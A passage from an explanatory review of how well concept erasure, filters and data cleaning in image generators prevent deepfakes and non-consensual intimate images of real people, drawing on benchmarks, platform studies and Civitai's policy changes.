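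Chen and colleagues also tested how well pictures matched ordinary captions with nothing to suppress. On a CLIP-based measure, MACE scored 16.4, compared with 23.2 for AdvUnlearn and 24.7 for ESD-u. The version of MACE that tried to erase all three themes had evidently stopped following prompts, so it may have avoided some unsafe pictures only because it failed to draw what the prompt described.

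People can also disappear selectively. Wei and colleagues compared pictures of "a person" with pictures of "a man" and "a woman". Their bias score is

B = similarity(person, man) − similarity(person, woman)

so a positive score means that the model's idea of a person leans male. It was 0.005 for the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and between 0.007 and 0.014 after ESD, depending on the type of concept erased. These are small numbers, but they all moved in the same direction. The paper also concludes that ESD consistently increased ethnic bias. Its main table doesn't support that, because the corresponding scores for Black and Asian people fell or stayed the same.

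### Old models and separate tests

The four side-effect benchmarks and the comparison by Chen and colleagues all use Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 or 2.1, which date from 2022. Entanglement very probably occurs in current generators too, since they also use the same weights for many things, but the benchmark numbers probably don't carry over. Bui and colleagues found that damage stayed local in version 2.1 too, but that the fragile concepts changed, with projectors affected instead of oboes. A developer therefore can't apply one model's list of side effects to another, even within the same family.

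Larger design changes make the old rankings even less useful. Jiang and colleagues found that some older erasure methods make single-stream generators produce noise, so the methods' good FID on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is irrelevant to those models. Kil and colleagues applied their method to Stable Diffusion 3 without changing the algorithm, but it doesn't edit the weights. Outsiders can't run the comparison on hosted models because they have no access to the weights before or after an edit.

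Comparisons between the approaches are also rare. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues ran the same prompts through Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was trained on cleaned data. It produced only 2.2% fewer unsafe pictures than version 1.4 overall, and 3.9% fewer with nudity. Pictures with nudity fell by 12.3% on I2P but rose by 16.3% on the template prompts. Data cleaning seems to have done very little in this test, though the loosened filter used for 2.1 never targeted violence or horror.

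EMMA's results are kinder to it. The table covers all seven I2P categories, including hate and self-harm.

| Model | Unsafe content when the prompt names it | Unsafe content from a long description | Similar harmless things drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 52.9% | 39.4% | 63.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, cleaned data | 33.8% | 43.9% | 73.2% |
| 1.4 with Unified Concept Editing | 37.6% | 33.3% | 61.9% |
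| 1.4 with MACE | 18.6% | 34.5% | 57.0% |
| 1.4 with ESD | 19.5% | 29.3% | 48.0% |

The cleaned model, version 2.1, draws harmless concepts related to the suppressed ones better than any of the other models, including the unedited one. It also produces less unsafe content when the prompt names that content, but more when the prompt only describes it. These differences can't be attributed to cleaning alone, because version 2.1 also has a different text encoder, which may interpret both kinds of prompt differently.

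None of these studies compares an input or output filter with the other safeguards. Companies measure their filters by wrongful refusals on private prompts, while academics measure erasure on public prompts by FID and damage to related concepts, such as a tiger losing its stripes. These results can't be compared directly. A fair test would send the same ordinary and unwanted requests through one generator, with each safeguard in turn, and count the usable pictures. Friedrich and colleagues have already trained matching models with and without unsafe pictures. Adding a filter to the model trained with unsafe pictures, and erasing nudity from a separate copy of it, would allow all three safeguards to be compared.

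## Does erasing a famous name protect real people?

Celebrity erasure protects famous people from users who type their names. A generator learns to connect an actress's name with her face by training on thousands of captioned photographs of her, and the edit breaks that connection. Methods such as MACE can do this for 100 celebrities at once. This is useful against somebody who makes a fake endorsement on impulse, but much less so against non-consensual intimate images, whose makers can often supply the face themselves.

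### Faces from outside the model

Most people don't appear in the training data often enough for a generator to connect their names with their faces. If a user types his neighbour's name, he gets a picture of a stranger, so she already has the protection that a perfect edit would give a celebrity. Erasing her name wouldn't make her safer, because the danger to her comes from photographs.

A user may upload a photograph of someone and ask the generator to alter it. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes undressing pictures in which the software changes only the clothed parts and leaves the face and background as they were. The generator doesn't need to be able to draw the person's face, because it is already in the photograph. Erasing a famous actress's name therefore stops a typed request, but a user can still upload one of her publicity photographs.

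A user can also train an add-on on pictures of one person. Most of these add-ons are LoRAs, the same kind of small file that MACE trains to remove a celebrity, but these add a face that the generator never learned or has lost. Erasing the person's name would probably do little to prevent this. In an experiment by Suriyakumar and colleagues, fine-tuning on *other* celebrities brought back many of the faces that MACE had erased, so training on pictures of the erased person should work at least as well.

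### Add-ons of real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 models labelled "Celebrity" on Civitai, a model-sharing site for hobbyists. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. The researchers also examined models for two popular families of generator on Civitai and Hugging Face, and found 2,083 that imitated real people. Of these, 96% depicted women.

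Download counts don't show how many pictures were made, since one file may go unused and another may produce thousands, or how many of those pictures were sexual. Only 0.2% of the "Celebrity" models were labelled "nude" and 14.5% "sexy", but uploaders had a reason to be discreet. Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people from its pages but not the models that could make them, so a model with modest sample pictures broke no rule.

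Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, reached a similar count using a different label. They found that 33,804 of Civitai's add-ons, or 15%, were marked as models of real people. They identified 8,243 individuals, and actors were the largest group. The true number of people is probably higher, because the researchers used language models to recognise the names and dropped uncertain cases, which would tend to exclude people with no public record.

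Some of the people depicted were not very famous. Hawkins and colleagues found a "Celebrity" model of someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a study of eight model-sharing sites, found 16 models of particular online creators that, according to the models' descriptions, were trained on pictures from social media. In at least one case, the pictures came partly from the woman's own accounts, including one on a subscription site.

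Civitai also let users offer payment for models and pictures they wanted. In 2023, the technology news site 404 Media reported that at least one of these requests was for a private person with no significant public presence online (*Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*). *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) later examined 4,847 paid requests. Of these, 323 were for real people, 289 of them women. Only 24 were openly sexual, though a model ordered for innocent portraits can produce other pictures too.

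### When anyone can be the target

A site that shares celebrity models will contain mostly celebrities. Cui and colleagues looked instead at a section of 4chan where people ask others to make sexual pictures. Over 41 days in early 2026, they collected 24,105 explicit AI-made pictures and videos of real people, and 55.8% depicted people who weren't celebrities. Of the 16,876 requests, 74.8% were for people who weren't celebrities.

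They counted any influencer with more than 10,000 followers as a celebrity, so the remaining people were mostly private individuals. Their classifier was right in 88% of test cases, so the 55.8% figure is somewhat uncertain, but the majority among requests is too large for errors on that scale to reverse easily. A bigger limitation is that they studied only one forum. Fake nudes of famous actresses are easy to find elsewhere, so people may come to such a forum mainly for pictures that don't exist yet.

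The source of the face seems to differ between celebrities and other people. Cui and colleagues traced 36% of the fully synthetic celebrity pictures to SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, compared with 18% of those showing other people. They attribute the difference to the many ready-made celebrity add-ons for SDXL. There is usually no add-on for a private person, but one photograph is enough to make an edited picture or a short video.

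Commercial undressing services also work from photographs, so their customers do not need to type a name that the generator recognises. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) reports that there are over 200 of these services and that they accept any picture a user uploads. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that 1,543 of 17,386 users in six Reddit communities for explicit AI content had mentioned at least one such app, and that most of the ten busiest promoters shared referral links to several.

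### Who goes on the list

Even for celebrities, a developer has to decide whose names to erase. The celebrity items in Cui and colleagues' collection depicted 2,700 people, but a few appeared very often. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows the maximum share of all abusive items that perfect erasure could have prevented.

| Names erased | Share of celebrity items | Share of all items |
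|---|---|---|
| The 10 most targeted | 15.7% | 6.9% |
| The 50 most targeted | 38.4% | 17.0% |
| All 2,700 | 100% | 44.2% |

The real benefit would be much smaller than the table shows, because the table is based on the assumption that every celebrity picture depended on what the generator had learned about the name. Still, erasing a short list of names brings much of the benefit, and current methods handle 50 names far better than thousands.

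The right list also depends on the harm. A provider worried about elections would start with politicians. Of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models in the Oxford study, 46 depicted people from film and television, 25 musicians, 14 adult performers and 13 internet personalities, none of whom would have been protected by a list of heads of government.

Shared names cause problems whichever list the provider chooses. An American actor and a British broadcaster are both called Chris Evans, and erasing the name may stop the model from depicting either of them. But for a private person called Chris Evans who wants a birthday card, erasure is less of an obstacle than a name filter. The filter might refuse his request, while the edited model would draw a man who doesn't look like the actor, and that would probably be good enough for him.

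The developer also has to revise the list of names to erase for every release. Creţu and colleagues confirmed that a model can't draw people who became famous too late for its training data, so those people don't need erasure until the developer trains the next model on newer pictures. The developer can't apply the revisions to copies of older models that people have already downloaded.

A person who asks for removal faces the same obstacle. The provider of a hosted model can add her name to a filter after verifying that she made the request, but the developer of an open model can only edit the next release. If she is a private person whose face the model never learned, the edit would achieve nothing.

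### Consent

An actress who wants to make a poster of herself and a stranger who wants to put her face in an advertisement without asking may type the same prompt. A generator can produce her likeness for both of them or, if it has been erased, for neither, because the weights contain no information about who is asking or what she has agreed to.

A filter can check the rest of the prompt as well as the name. In 2023 Civitai began blocking prompts that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. Users could still request images of the same celebrity at a lectern or on a bicycle.

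But a rule about words is only a rough substitute for consent. Ghosh and colleagues found four paid requests in which users claimed to want pictures of themselves or a spouse. In one, the user said that the sample pictures showed his wife, but only after other people had questioned the request. Nobody could check this, and the woman had no way to confirm or deny it. A hosted service could at least ask the person depicted for proof, but with an open model there is no company in between to do so.

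### What the model-sharing sites changed

If measures aimed at names or weights can't stop an add-on, the sites that distribute add-ons are an obvious place to intervene. Civitai, one such site, tightened its rules in stages.

| Date | Change at Civitai | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Banned paid requests for real people | Users continued to post them |
| April 2025 | Banned some sexual content, stopped paying for likenesses and made them harder to find | New harmful models fell only from 451 in April to 446 in May |
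| May 2025 | Banned all models and pictures of real people | Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, and users put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face |

The first rule failed mainly for lack of enforcement. Civitai already had a notice that limited requests for pictures of real people to innocuous ones and told the person depicted how to ask for removal. Ghosh and colleagues found the notice on 86% of the innocuous requests but only 58% of the sexual ones.

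Pressure from payment companies led to the later changes. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes the April rules as a response to this pressure. Civitai still lost its card processor a month later, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that card payments were to stop on 23 May. Civitai announced the ban in *Policy Update* (2025), describing it as a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment partners. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*, another model-sharing site then restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure and called the restrictions temporary.

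This pressure achieved within weeks what Civitai's own rules had not achieved in years, but the resulting ban is indiscriminate. It covers public figures as well as private individuals, and even pictures suitable for children. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* notes that the deleted models included two of Vladimir Putin, which people might well have used for satire, and payment companies can set their conditions without consulting satirists.

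How well the ban worked depends on what you count. About a tenth of the deleted models reappeared on Hugging Face, and many had uninformative names, so a casual visitor would not have found them. In data updated to May 2026, Wang and colleagues found only 935 models openly advertising the likeness of real people across the eight sites. They used keyword searches, so their total isn't comparable with the tens of thousands on Civitai before the ban, but it suggests that such models became much less visible.

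Determined users could still get them. Cui and colleagues found that 63% of the explicit add-ons forum members shared through one archive had disappeared from their original site at least once but could still be downloaded. Wang and colleagues found 997 harmful models of all kinds that Civitai had removed but that were still available through an archive site. They also saw a huge number of models reach the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's new rules, and describe this as a migration. Since the archive copies models from other sites, it may have been one bulk import rather than thousands of separate decisions by uploaders.

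Hawkins and colleagues read Hugging Face's rules as forbidding nearly all models of real people, because the site bans content published without the consent of those it represents. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade such models. Kamachee and colleagues report that some of the copied models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

All these figures count files, so they don't show whether people made fewer abusive pictures after the ban. Even if every model of a real person were deleted, people could still make such pictures from an uploaded photograph, which needs no add-on.

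### Removing nudity instead of names

Many of these difficulties disappear if the generator can't draw naked bodies. The developer then doesn't need a list of names, updates for newly famous people or data about anyone's face. A schoolgirl whose classmate uploads her photograph gets the same protection as a film star. For preventing non-consensual nudes, this is clearly a better aim than erasing names, because many of the victims aren't famous.

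Hobbyists made few explicit versions of Stable Diffusion 2.x, a cleaned model, which is some evidence that cleaning discourages such versions. Wan is a counterexample. Its developers used filtering, yet Cui and colleagues traced 66.5% of the videos in their collection to it, and they note that users can still fine-tune it to produce explicit content.

Restoring 1,000 erased names takes a separate add-on for each person, whereas one good add-on can undo the removal of nudity and let the model make nude images of anyone. A developer could remove both, so that making an explicit picture of an actress from her name would require two add-ons, but a user who uploads her photograph needs only the one for nudity.

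Tests by Moon and colleagues suggest that removing nudity also tends to damage more harmless output than removing celebrities does. A generator that can't produce nudity can still put a stranger in a bikini, as Grok did, or show a politician taking a bribe. Erasing the politician's name directly addresses the second problem, at least for users who have no photograph or add-on.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards are worthwhile when other developers release models without them, because obstacles reduce harm even if they can't prevent it, and because a small number of models account for most of the abuse. That concentration gives each major developer influence, but it may also mean that users choose whichever capable model has the fewest safeguards. Kamachee and colleagues found no mention of concept erasure, or of similar training applied to a finished model, in the reports on ten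 popular open video generators. Half of the licences mentioned non-consensual intimate images, but a licence can't stop someone who has downloaded a model from making them.

A company can do more when it runs the model itself. OpenAI kept DALL·E 2 on its own servers behind several filters, and Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it to make such pictures of individuals at scale. Many add-ons also run on company servers. Wang and colleagues found that two commercial services offered 3,930 of the harmful models they had collected. Those services could refuse to load a model of a real person, or check each finished picture, whatever the original developer had done to the weights.

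### Four situations

| Situation | Concept erasure | Filters | Data cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user types a celebrity's name | **Helps**, because it breaks the link between her name and her face, provided she is on the list | **Help on a hosted model**, because they can block her name or face, or only sexual requests about her | **Helps in principle**, because the model can't learn a face it never sees, but many pictures of her have captions that don't name her |
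| A user uploads someone's photograph | **Erasing a name does nothing**, because the photograph supplies the face; erasing nudity hinders undressing until someone restores it | **Strongest option on a hosted model**, because they can check the photograph and request together without identifying anyone | **Removing her pictures does nothing**, because the user brings one; removing nudity hinders undressing |
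| A user has an add-on of a private person | **Erasing a name does nothing**, because the add-on supplies a face the model never learned; erasing nudity forces the user to restore that too | **Little use on a home computer**, where the user can delete them; a service that runs add-ons can refuse to load this one | **Can't remove her face**, because it was never in the data; removing nudity means the user needs more than the add-on |
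| A user wants an explicit picture of nobody in particular | **Erasing names is irrelevant**, because there is no real person; erasing nudity reduces such pictures but can spoil harmless ones | **Most flexible on a hosted model**, because the provider can set different limits for adults and children | **Reduces such pictures**, because the model sees less nudity, but it may still combine what it learned from harmless ones |
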